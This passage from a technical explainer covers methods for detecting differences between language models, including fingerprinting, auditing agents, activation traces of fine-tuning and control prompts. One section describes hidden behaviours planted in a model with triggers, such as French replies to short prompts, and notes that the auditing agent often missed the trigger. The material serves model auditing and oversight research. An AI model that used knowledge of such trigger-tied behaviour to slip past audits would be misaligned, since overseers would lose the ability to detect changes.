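- **Continuation:** the candidates receive the first part of the service's answer and continue it, and AdaptPrint compares their text with the rest of the original answer.
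- **Follow-up:** the separate model reads the service's answer and writes another question about it. The service and the candidates all answer this question after seeing the first exchange.

The similarity score gives equal weight to closeness in meaning, measured with embeddings, and overlap in short word sequences. In the continuation and follow-up tests, the service's own answer is a large part of the prompt, which should reduce the influence of the hidden instructions.

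Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. Using three initial questions per service, AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first 80.6% of the time. The next best method, Shao and colleagues' ZeroPrint, did so 48.1% of the time. That comparison favoured AdaptPrint, because ZeroPrint's reference answers came from a single general system prompt. When ZeroPrint also had references from the other system prompts and both methods chose among only 12 candidates, the gap narrowed, with AdaptPrint at 87.0% and ZeroPrint at 78.2%.

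On their own, follow-up questions were 67.6% accurate, continuation 66.2% and direct probing 61.6%. Adding follow-up questions to the other two tests raised accuracy from 73.6% to 80.6%. Asking about more topics helped more, since all three tests together averaged 62% with a single initial question. The results are therefore good evidence for asking several well-chosen questions, and more modest evidence for adapting them to earlier answers.

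Adaptive questions differ from service to service, so an investigator can't compare two services' scores question by question. Recording all the questions and sending them to every service would solve this, but some of the questions each service received would no longer follow from its own answers.

### Agents that look for differences

An automated agent can run the whole search, including deciding what kind of difference to look for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built such an agent from a language model that can send prompts to two other models and read their answers. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as one for a haiku about a rainy morning, and lasts at most ten turns. On each turn the agent can request up to five responses from each model.

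The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical and to explore widely. If it notices a pattern, it must try to refute the pattern on new prompts. It then reports what the difference is and when it occurs, or that it found none. In 50 runs, the agent reported nearly 50 differences between Gemini models, and the ones the team spot-checked held up.

An agent that reports something on almost every run needs a null comparison, so the team ran it on two copies of the same model. They describe the rate of false findings as low and expect that having a separate agent do the final check would reduce it further.

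The team also planted differences by giving one model hidden instructions. In one case, the model replied in French to any prompt shorter than 30 words. The agent correctly reported that the model answered short English prompts in French, and put the limit at roughly 175 characters. It was generally better at identifying a behaviour than its trigger. One model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the indentation but not its connection to animals.

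A similar agent that had access only to the altered model did worse on almost all of the subtler behaviours. In the indentation case, it reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may well have been true but had nothing to do with the planted change. Comparing two models helps because the agent can ignore oddities that they share.

The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is female. It reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting and identified itself as an AI less often. These differences seemed real and were the most conspicuous ones, but the agent missed the intended difference, which an auditor would most want to know about. A reader of the team's post pointed out that the training examples were short, plain paragraphs, which would explain the change in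 style.

### What the prompts cannot show by themselves

A collection of disagreements doesn't show how common disagreement is. Suppose an investigator finds 100 prompts on which models A and B disagree, and 100 on which A and C disagree. Both pairs disagree on every prompt kept, but A and B might disagree on one user request in ten, and A and C on one in a million. To estimate those rates, the investigator needs to know how the search drew its candidates and how many it rejected, and then correct for the selection.

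Searching for prompts on which models differ can even reverse a ranking. Golan and colleagues compared two ways of calculating a sentence's probability with models such as BERT, which read the words on both sides of a gap. An existing method, which adds up the log probability of each token given all the others, matched human judgments of random natural sentences at least as well as the researchers' own method. But on sentences they searched out because the two methods disagreed, their own method matched human judgments clearly better.

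The existing method gave high scores to nonsense such as "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub", because the pieces of a long word predict one another well. The sentences found by search revealed this flaw. It makes the method a poor choice for scoring strange text, but someone who scores only ordinary sentences would lose little by using it.

Disagreements also don't show how much a difference matters. The output on a border input can change after a single step of fine-tuning, which users might never notice, or after the replacement of the whole model, as at Together AI. The test may flag both changes in the same way. Judging their importance requires measuring harm or quality on prompts that matter to users.

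A search for disagreement also misses any error that both models make. If two chatbots give the same wrong dose for a medicine, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, but a diagnostic task with a known correct answer would.

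## Do results on one kind of prompt carry over to another?

Results appear to carry over only partly, so an investigator can't safely fill the whole bank with whichever kind of prompt is easiest to produce. There is good evidence that prompts unrelated to the difference between two models can show that the models differ. For example, a one-letter prompt can detect fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. There is much weaker evidence that such prompts can predict how large the difference is for users or what it concerns. Border inputs found on one model rarely work on another, and Krishna and colleagues' question-answering models disagreed far more on random queries than on ordinary questions.

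### Relations among prompts that survive nonsense

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, give the best reason to think that responses to nonsense contain information about responses to ordinary text. They arrange a model's outputs in a table called the logit matrix. Each row belongs to a prompt $h$. Each continuation $f$ has a group of columns, one for every token $z$ that could come after it. The entry is

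$$L[z\mid h\circ f]=\log P(z\mid h\circ f)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log P(z'\mid h\circ f),$$

where $h\circ f$ is the prompt followed by the continuation and $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. The second term is the average log probability over the vocabulary, so the entry measures how strongly the model favours $z$ compared with other tokens.

The rows are related. Suppose only three tokens can come next, and after some continuation the entries are (2, 0, −2) for prompt A, (0, 2, −2) for prompt B and (1, 1, −2) for prompt C. C's entries are half of A's plus half of B's. If this holds for every continuation, we can predict C's entries from A's and B's. After a continuation that gives (1, −1, 0) for A and (−1, 3, −2) for B, C's entries must be (0, 1, −1).

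Golowich and colleagues computed parts of this table for five small open models, using up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations and keeping 50 likely tokens per continuation. A table built from far fewer independent rows came close to the real one, so many such relations held approximately. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b did not show this structure, so the structure comes from training and not simply from the model's design.

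They then shuffled all the tokens among OLMo-1b's continuations, which turned the continuations into nonsense, and compared the relations among prompts before and after. The relations largely survived, with far more overlap than chance would produce. The prompts themselves were still passages from Wikipedia.

A harder experiment used nonsense prompts as well. The researchers took 50 Wikipedia passages as targets and looked for weights $v_h$ with which the rows of many shuffled prompts would add up to the target's row. To write a continuation of the target, they gave the model each shuffled prompt followed by the text so far, and drew the next token from

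$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h v_h\,L[\,\cdot\mid h\circ z_{1:t-1}]\Big),$$

where $z_{1:t-1}$ is the text so far. They generated 15 tokens at a time and measured the error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The error was generally larger than with ordinary Wikipedia passages in place of the shuffled prompts. It was still smaller than the error from using an earlier training checkpoint of the same model, and the generated text usually reflected the target's content.

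However, to find the weights, Golowich and colleagues still had to send the model the ordinary target passage, followed by each nonsense continuation. They expect that a second model could supply the weights, since different models show similar relations, but they leave this to future work. They also studied how prompts relate within a model and did not test whether a difference between two models on nonsense predicts their difference on ordinary text.

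### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared pairs of models. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, starting from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, for instance about baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful medical, sporting or financial advice, and six on a game that involves keeping a word secret. The last was trained on lists of numbers and afterwards showed a preference for cats.

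The researchers ran 10,000 samples of general text through each fine-tuned model and its original. They recorded the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, in the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position $j$ they computed the average difference,

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right),$$

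where $h_j(x_i)$ is the list of activations at position $j$ of text $x_i$. Differences that depend on the individual text mostly cancel out in the average, leaving any constant shift.

This shift contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. When the researchers used a technique called Patchscope to translate it into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When they added a magnified version of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, its answers resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "cat coffee".

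Finally, they gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Other agents could only chat with the two models. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general subject.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
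|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Although the chat-only agents could choose their own prompts, they did much worse, except on the secret-word models, whose answers openly revealed the game. A change that is easy to read in a model's activations on unrelated text can therefore be hard to find in its answers.

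The traces depend heavily on how narrow the training is. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring text about baking. To test this, they removed the shift from three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting general text. The third model's result was harder to interpret because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that replacing them with almost anything disrupted the model.

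Mixing even one part general text into ten parts fine-tuning data substantially weakened the traces. With equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Updates to commercial models probably resemble this broad training more than narrow fine-tuning on cake recipes, so an auditor shouldn't expect to learn an update's purpose by probing the model with unrelated text.

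Minder and colleagues also caution that their language-model graders and agents add noise, and that it is unclear what produces the traces and under what conditions they appear. Their 10,000 samples were real text from the web, so the study shows that traces carry over to unrelated natural prompts, but it did not test random tokens.

### How models process unnatural prompts

Other experiments show that models process natural and unnatural prompts differently, which makes it riskier to generalize from one to the other. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely a model spreads the tokens of a prompt through its internal space. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction $i$, their measure, prompt entropy, is

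$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy is zero if all the variation lies along one direction and 2.08 if it is spread evenly over eight. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, replacing more of a prompt's tokens with random ones raised the entropy, mainly in the first few layers and less in deeper ones.

A comparison based on early layers could therefore give quite different results on random and natural prompts. The stability of the deeper layers is weak evidence that results carry over, because two prompts can have the same entropy but entirely different content. The experiment covered only one model, so it did not examine differences between models.

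*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) reports a sharper contrast. It compares human-written prompts with machine-optimized ones in two versions of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The models had to recall facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. For that task, a search found that putting "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name worked better than "belongs to the continent of". Across all tasks, the larger model was 46.1% accurate with optimized token sequences and 28.8% accurate with human-written prompts.

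The two kinds of prompt activated largely different neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. These ranges include optimized prompts made of raw vectors, which a customer could not send to a text service. The correlations below are for the larger model and exclude those prompts.

| Pairs of prompts compared | Correlation of similar wording with equal answers | Correlation of shared neurons with equal answers |
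|---|---|---|
| Both human-written | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Both optimized | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Two human-written prompts that activate the same neurons tend to get the same answers, but shared neurons are a poor predictor of shared answers when one of the prompts is optimized. Comparing models with a bank of only optimized prompts might therefore test parts of the models that ordinary requests rarely use. Neuron overlap between human-written and optimized prompts was somewhat higher in the larger OPT model, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two kinds may shrink as models grow. However, the larger model has only 1.3 billion parameters, and neither model was tuned to follow instructions.

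Later work by some of the same researchers suggests the separation is less complete. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made a model write exactly the same continuation as it did after a passage from Wikipedia. They found 208 for their main model, Pythia-6.9B, then damaged these prompts and the Wikipedia passages in the same ways.

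Rakotonirina and colleagues found that 73.2% of the optimized prompts and more than 99.5% of the natural ones contained at least one token they could remove without changing the model's continuation. On average, they could remove 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt. The last token was the hardest to remove from either kind, and shuffling the tokens almost always changed the continuation. They conclude that optimized prompts exploit general features of how models process text.

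This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because two prompts can activate different neurons and still be equally sensitive to damage. The similarity was also weaker in OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model tested. Only 27% of its optimized prompts had an unnecessary token, compared with 92% of its natural prompts. The natural prompts were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to contain one, but 90% still had an unnecessary token among their last ten.

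Both studies used prompts that a search had tuned to produce a particular output. Randomly drawn tokens are not tuned for any output, and models may process them in yet another way.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Results can fail to carry over even between collections of natural text. Researchers often try to work out what a neuron detects by finding the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with four collections of sentences and found that what a neuron appeared to detect depended on the collection.

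On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, it seemed to detect historical events or sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The neurons examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four text collections. Randomly chosen combinations of neurons produced patterns that looked just as meaningful.

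Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is partly because the collections are narrow and occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in one region need not resemble those in another. Within any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they checked. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still more than coincidence would explain.

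BERT is outdated, and the problem may not affect all neurons equally. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next token should behave more consistently, although it doesn't rule out the same illusion. A difference between two models found on one collection can be real even if what it seems to be about is an accident of that collection.

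### Changes in the weights and behaviour tied to an input

The evidence conflicts less than it seems if we separate changes spread through a model's weights from behaviours tied to particular inputs. Fine-tuning on documents about cakes can shift a model's activations on almost any text, so almost any prompt can reveal the change. But one model in Google DeepMind's tests replied in French only to prompts shorter than 30 words, so even a million longer prompts would not reveal that behaviour.

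The same change to a model can add a behavior that appears only on certain prompts and also disturb responses to unrelated ones. Google DeepMind's team used a hidden instruction to make the model answer short prompts in French, which did not change its weights. If developers trained the same rule into a model, the training would probably alter its responses to unrelated prompts too. Requesting log probabilities for a one-letter prompt could then detect the update, but would not show that the model now answers short prompts in French.

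The logit matrix makes the distinction more precise. Let $\ell_f(x)$ and $\ell_g(x)$ be the rows for prompt $x$ in models $f$ and $g$. If the same weights $v_h$ express $x$ in terms of the nonsense prompts in both models, subtracting one relation from the other gives

$$\ell_g(x)-\ell_f(x)\approx\sum_h v_h\,[\,\ell_g(h)-\ell_f(h)\,].$$

An investigator could then calculate the difference on the ordinary prompt from the differences on the nonsense prompts. In the earlier example, C's row was half of A's plus half of B's. If an update raises one entry by 0.2 for A and by 0.4 for B, it should raise C's by 0.3. But if the update also adds a rule that applies only to C, C's entry could rise by 5 while A's and B's still rise by only 0.2 and 0.4. The relation between the prompts would no longer hold in the updated model, and an investigator who relied on it would miss the most important change.

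Golowich and colleagues did not test whether a model and its fine-tuned copy share these weights. Even if the two models do, the approximation may be too rough to predict the effects of a small update.

### When only text is available

Most of these experiments used information that customers don't have. Building the logit matrix requires log probabilities for many chosen tokens, while the studies of neurons and activations require the model's weights. A change to the model shows up in its text only if it affects which tokens the model picks, so a small update that can be detected from log probabilities in a few requests may take thousands of text responses to detect.

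Larger changes to a model can show up on other kinds of text. Gao and colleagues detected training on computer code from responses to Wikipedia passages. But some endpoints that passed their test on Wikipedia failed it on programming problems. Finding no difference on one kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence that the models agree on other kinds, though finding a difference is good evidence that they differ.

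None of these experiments directly tested whether the size of a difference between models' text responses carries over from one kind of prompt to another. A suitable test would measure how much the responses of many pairs of models differ on user requests and on random tokens, then check whether the pairs that differ most on one also differ most on the other. It would need a null comparison for each kind of prompt, since responses to random tokens may vary more from run to run. The correlation of 0.78 that Wu and colleagues reported comes closest, but it is between question answering and sentence completion, which are both much closer to ordinary language than random tokens are.

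## What neutral control prompts establish

A discrepancy between two models can have causes other than the one an investigator suspects. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether an update changed its chatbot's medical answers in particular. On 200 medical questions, the old and new versions have an average discrepancy of 0.30. Some of that may come from run-to-run variation, from a change that appears whatever the question, such as a new greeting, or from the length or layout of the questions. Different controls test these explanations.

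| Control | What the investigator sends | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null comparison | The same prompts to two copies of one model | Responses vary from run to run |
| Content-free prompts | An empty string, "N/A" or something similar to both models | The models have different default outputs |
| Matched unrelated prompts | Prompts on another subject with the same length, format and probability | The models react differently to the form of the prompts |
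| Mismatched prompts | One prompt to the first model and a different prompt to the second | Any two models' responses have something in common |

With content-free or matched prompts, the investigator can calculate an adjusted effect, which is the average discrepancy on the test prompts minus the average on the controls:

$$A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(f(x_i),g(x_i))-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(f(c_j),g(c_j)),$$

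where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the test prompts and $c_1,\dots,c_k$ the controls. If 200 cooking questions of the same length and format give the clinic an average discrepancy of 0.22, the adjusted effect is 0.08. This answers a narrower question than the original 0.30 did, namely how much more the two versions differ on medicine than on a comparable subject.

### Default preferences and contextual calibration

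Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of content-free prompts in *Calibrate Before Use*. They wanted to make GPT-3 more accurate, not to compare models. They gave it a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label another. Changing only the order of the examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%, partly because the model favoured certain labels, such as the label of the last example.

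To measure this preference, they kept the examples and replaced the new review with a content-free input, "N/A". After one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability on the content-free input and picks the label with the highest result. Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing by 61.8% and 38.2% gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the prediction changes to "Negative". Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting log probabilities, so the correction has the same form as the adjusted effect.

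Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, uses a model's average results for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They tested it on GPT-3, which is now obsolete, but *RBCorr* (2026) still compares its own method with contextual calibration. If one model labels 60% of reviews positive and another labels 50%, a content-free prompt can also help show whether the first simply favours the word "Positive".

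Contextual calibration assumes that a content-free input should ideally make all labels equally probable, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. This assumption often fails because strings that look empty to a person can still affect a model's predictions. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" skewed its answers towards "positive" on sentiment tasks, presumably because "N/A" reads as slightly negative. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a different failure on a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" fills both slots, the two texts match, and the model tends to predict that one follows from the other.

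Calibrating with "N/A" can greatly lower a model's score. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on three sets of tweets, scoring it from 0 to 100 with every label weighted equally. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 56.0 without calibration, 30.9 after calibration with "N/A", and 65.9 after calibration with random words from the tweets. With eight examples in the prompt, calibrating with "N/A" lowered the score only from 50.8 to 48.4.

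Random words can still favor one label, depending on where they come from. When a model had to label tweets as hateful or neutral, it showed no preference on random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% on random words from the tweets. Both are reasonable controls. The English words measure the model's preference for a label, while the words from the tweets also measure the effect of the vocabulary. An investigator who uses only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about why a model calls so many tweets hateful.

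### When a control responds to the difference

A content-free prompt creates a further problem in a comparison of two models, because it may respond to the very difference that the investigator wants to measure. The values that Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, collected for a different purpose show how serious this can be. He measured how strongly a model concentrates probability on a few tokens, using

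$$\mathrm{ED}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\ln V},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the token probabilities, which has the same formula as Skean and colleagues' prompt entropy. ED, or entropic deviation, is 0 when all tokens are equally probable and 1 when one token is certain. With a vocabulary of four tokens, two of them equally probable and the others impossible, it is 0.5.

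Hryszko's main study covered three transformers and Mamba2. Most current language models are transformers, while Mamba2 processes text with a different mechanism. The study used passages from Wikipedia, news, fiction and computer code as meaningful prompts, along with five kinds of neutral prompt.

| Prompts | Average ED, three transformers | ED, Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful prompts, average | 0.338 | 0.670 |
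| Neutral prompts, average | 0.297 | 0.620 |
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| Requests for random output | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| Stubs such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| Empty string | 0.314 | 0.704 |

Mamba2 exceeded the transformers by 0.332 on meaningful prompts and by 0.323 on neutral prompts. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 0.009, so the adjustment would remove 97% of a large and real difference. The adjusted effect would correctly show that the difference hardly depends on meaningful content, but reading it as the size of the difference would make the models seem nearly identical.

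The choice of neutral prompt also affects the results. For Mamba2, the empty string gave a higher value than news (0.648), Wikipedia (0.662) or fiction (0.675), so if it were the only control, most meaningful text would appear to have a negative effect. Even with an empty string, the tokenizer adds a start-of-text marker, and models tuned for chat may behave as if they had received hidden instructions.

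From these results, Hryszko calculates that 87% to 93% of the concentration on meaningful prompts is intrinsic to the models' weights. That claim is probably too strong, because each response ran to about 500 tokens. After the first few tokens, the model was continuing its own text, which may have been meaningful. An investigator who wants to measure the response to a neutral prompt alone should look at the first token.

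A change in the model can affect its predictions even at the first token, which is why the log probabilities after the letter "x" can reveal fine-tuning. A prompt that reveals such changes cannot serve as a baseline unaffected by them. Subtracting the results for content-free controls therefore removes most of a change that affects all of a model's responses, but keeps a change that depends on the subject of the prompt. This is useful for finding the cause of a change, but not for estimating how much users will notice.

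### Controls matched in form

Content-free prompts are usually short, while test prompts are often long and follow a set format. Fei and colleagues found that random text corrected GPT-J better when it was about as long as the real inputs. A matched control keeps features of the test prompt such as length and format and changes only its content.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built unusually careful neutral controls. To find the attention heads that help a model follow an instruction, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text and kept the question after it and the prompt's layout the same. They tried three replacements, each matched to the original instruction in length and log probability.

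| Replacement | How they chose it | Example for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | Draw each token from those about as probable as the instruction's token at that position | "Success bearings line example" |
| Real text | From about 65,000 snippets of Wikipedia, take the 100 closest in length, then the closest in log probability | "The adult cattle egret" |
| Another task's instruction | Apply the same matching to instructions for other tasks | "Provide the plural version" |

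The search for the first replacement started with tokens whose log probability was within 0.1 of the original's. If there were none, it widened the range in steps of 0.1 until it found at least one. The resulting prompt usually looks like gibberish even though its probability matches that of a sensible instruction, so equally probable prompts are not necessarily equally natural.

The three replacements led to broadly similar sets of attention heads, but instructions for other tasks gave somewhat different results from the other two. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this is because "Provide the plural version" is still an instruction to perform a task. Comparing it with "Create an opposing term" isolates the effect of the particular task, while comparing either instruction with a fact about egrets also includes the effect of receiving any instruction. In the clinic's case, cooking questions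 are a better control than encyclopedia passages if the aim is to isolate medicine, because the cooking and medical prompts both ask for advice.

Davidson and colleagues matched their controls separately for each model, because the same text has different probabilities under different models. An investigator comparing two models needs controls that match the test prompts under both, which will rule out many candidates. If a service does not return the probability of a prompt, the investigator can match length and format directly and estimate probability with an open model, although the match will be rougher.

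### Similarity that any two models share

Two unrelated models may respond alike because they have similar vocabularies or because both favour common words. Mismatched prompts measure this kind of similarity. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, used them in a method for tracing the origins of models with public weights. They gave 32 models 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed the 20 tokens that each model favoured most at a layer near its output. To compare two models on a statement, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 8 tokens contain 32 different tokens, so their similarity is 8/32, or 0.25.

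For each pair of models, the control compared one model's list for a statement with the other model's list for a different statement, using 200 random mismatches. Because the statements differ, any overlap has little to do with their content. The overlap averaged 0.089 for pairs with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for pairs with different ones. Among pairs from the same family, it ranged from 0.027 for Llama to 0.128 for Qwen2.5.

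Subtracting this overlap can change which models rank as more similar. Before the correction, the Qwen3 models had an average similarity of 0.374 to one another, higher than the 0.343 between the two Mistral models. After it, the Qwen3 average was 0.260, lower than the Mistral pair's 0.280. The correction made scores easier to compare across tokenizers but slightly worse at separating related models from unrelated ones, as the ROC AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.847.

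Models with no documented relationship still had a corrected similarity of 0.17. Any competent model should favour "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and mismatched prompts cannot remove this kind of agreement. To show that two models are related, an investigator should therefore compare their score with the scores of unrelated pairs, not with zero. Models fine-tuned from a known base had an average corrected similarity of 0.33 to that base. However, the scores for different relationships overlapped, so Wu and colleagues advise against using these averages as thresholds for individual pairs.

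The mismatched prompts need not be chosen at random. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, paired each prompt with others on similar subjects. He wanted to know whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write similar stories merely because they receive the same prompt. The data were 51,240 stories from 10,248 prompts, with 213 coded features such as the narrator's viewpoint and the order of events. For each prompt, he compared two distances: the distance between stories that two models wrote from the same prompt, and the distance between one model's story and the other's stories from the three most similar prompts. His index is a ratio,

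$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{D_{\text{matched}}-D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}.$$

If stories from similar prompts are 0.50 apart and stories from the same prompt are 0.30 apart, the index is 0.40 and the plain difference is 0.20. The two measures can rank pairs of models differently, so the investigator should choose one in advance.

The index averaged 0.409, meaning that stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer. The result depended heavily on how similar the control prompts were. When Payam used only the closest control and kept only the 690 prompts whose closest control passed a strict similarity threshold, the index fell to 0.250. A stricter threshold left 383 prompts and an index of 0.174. These smaller sets contain different prompts, so closer matching may not explain the whole fall. But some fall is inevitable, because a control identical to the test prompt would make the two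 distances equal and the index zero.

For the same reason, the index can't measure how similar the models' writing is in general. If all five models tended to produce the same plots whatever the prompt, both distances would be small and the index could still be low. Payam therefore describes it as a contrast with the chosen controls, not as a tendency independent of prompts. The index also depends on the choice of $d$. For 40 prompts and 14 features, it was 0.380 with the dataset's original coding and 0.187 after he recoded the stories.

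### Why a null comparison is still needed

Subtracting the result on control prompts cancels run-to-run variation only if responses vary as much on those prompts as on the clinic's medical ones. This is unlikely, because a question about a persistent cough has many more acceptable answers than one about boiling an egg. The clinic could estimate the variation that remains by repeating the whole measurement with two copies of the old version.

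| Comparison | Medical questions | Cooking questions | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version and new version | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Two copies of the old version | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Excess over the null comparison | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An adjusted effect of 0.06 would have appeared without any update, so only about 0.02 of the original 0.08 is specific to medicine. The null comparison also tests whether the controls were neutral. The cooking answers changed by 0.10 more than chance variation explains, so the update affected them too. Subtracting their change therefore removed most of a real change in the medical answers. That real change, 0.12 beyond chance, is what matters to a doctor who relies on the answers. For an engineer looking for the cause, the remaining 0.02 suggests that the update changed the chatbot's answers generally.

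For most measures of discrepancy, subtracting the null value is an approximation. It is exact for squared distances between embeddings if the responses are independent:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_f-\mu_g\rVert^2+\sigma_f^2+\sigma_g^2,$$

where $\mu_f$ and $\mu_g$ are the models' average embeddings for the prompt and $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ measure how much their responses scatter around those averages. Two copies of $f$ give $2\sigma_f^2$ and two copies of $g$ give $2\sigma_g^2$, so the average of the two null comparisons is exactly the noise in the comparison of $f$ with $g$. Using copies of only one model would give the wrong baseline if an update had also made the responses more or less varied.

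Suppose the models' averages are 1 apart and each model's scatter is 4. The comparison between models gives 9 and the null comparison gives 8, so subtracting gives the correct value of 1. If the investigator took square roots before subtracting, the result would be 3 − 2.83, or 0.17, whereas the same gap with no scatter would give 1. With ordinary distances, a change can therefore look smaller on prompts that produce varied responses, even after subtracting the noise. The MMD in Gao and colleagues' test avoids this because its formula already includes how similar each model's responses are to one another.

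A single null comparison gives only a baseline. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the investigator has to repeat the comparison many times, including any search used to choose the prompts. If 10 out of 100 repetitions give an adjusted effect of at least 0.08, an effect of 0.08 is weak evidence of a change specific to medicine. The test and control prompts should also alternate in time, because measurements can drift. Hryszko found that his measure rose by about 0.000015 per response during long runs, possibly because of changes in the hardware. Over 1,000 responses, that drift would add 0.015, more than a third of the gap between meaningful and neutral prompts in the transformers.

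The investigator also has to decide what counts as a copy of the same model. In Wu and colleagues' study, running a model at 32-bit and 16-bit precision gave a raw similarity of 0.98. Reducing one model to 8 bits gave 0.92, and reducing two models to 4 bits gave 0.85 and 0.82. An auditor who accepts 8-bit service as honest should include an 8-bit copy in the null comparison, or the test may flag providers for using it. Accepting 4-bit copies would make the test much less useful, because the most similar pair of different models, the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 32B, scored 0.81.

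## Using adversarially selected prompts without biasing the conclusion

A search for prompts on which two models differ will almost always find some, even if the models are identical. Treating these prompts as a random sample can be misleading. Some of the differences may be large only because of noise, and others may be real but much larger than those on the prompts the search rejected. Collecting new responses to the same prompts corrects for the noise, but it doesn't make the prompts representative.

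### Selection on noise

Suppose two models are identical, and the investigator has subtracted the baseline from a null comparison, so the true discrepancy on every prompt is zero. Each measurement still contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the investigator measures 1,000 candidates and keeps the ten with the largest discrepancies, those ten will average about 0.08, because the top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. On fresh responses, the same ten prompts will average about zero.

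A larger search makes the problem worse. The ten largest of 100,000 measurements would average about 0.12. Averaging four measurements of each candidate halves the noise and therefore these figures.

When the models do differ, noise exaggerates the difference on the selected prompts. Suppose the true discrepancies average 0.10 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The ten largest of 1,000 measurements would average 0.21, but fresh responses to those prompts would average 0.16, because half of the original excess over 0.10 was noise.

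Significance tests have the same weakness. Suppose two models differ on 10 of 1,000 prompts, and the investigator tests every prompt with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The tests would flag about 8 real differences and 50 false ones. Testing the flagged prompts again on fresh responses would leave about 6 real differences and 2 or 3 false ones.

### Real differences on unrepresentative prompts

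Now suppose there is no noise at all. Of 1,000 prompts, 990 have a discrepancy of 0.01 and 10 have a discrepancy of 0.50, so the mean is

$$\frac{990\times 0.01+10\times 0.50}{1000}=0.0149.$$

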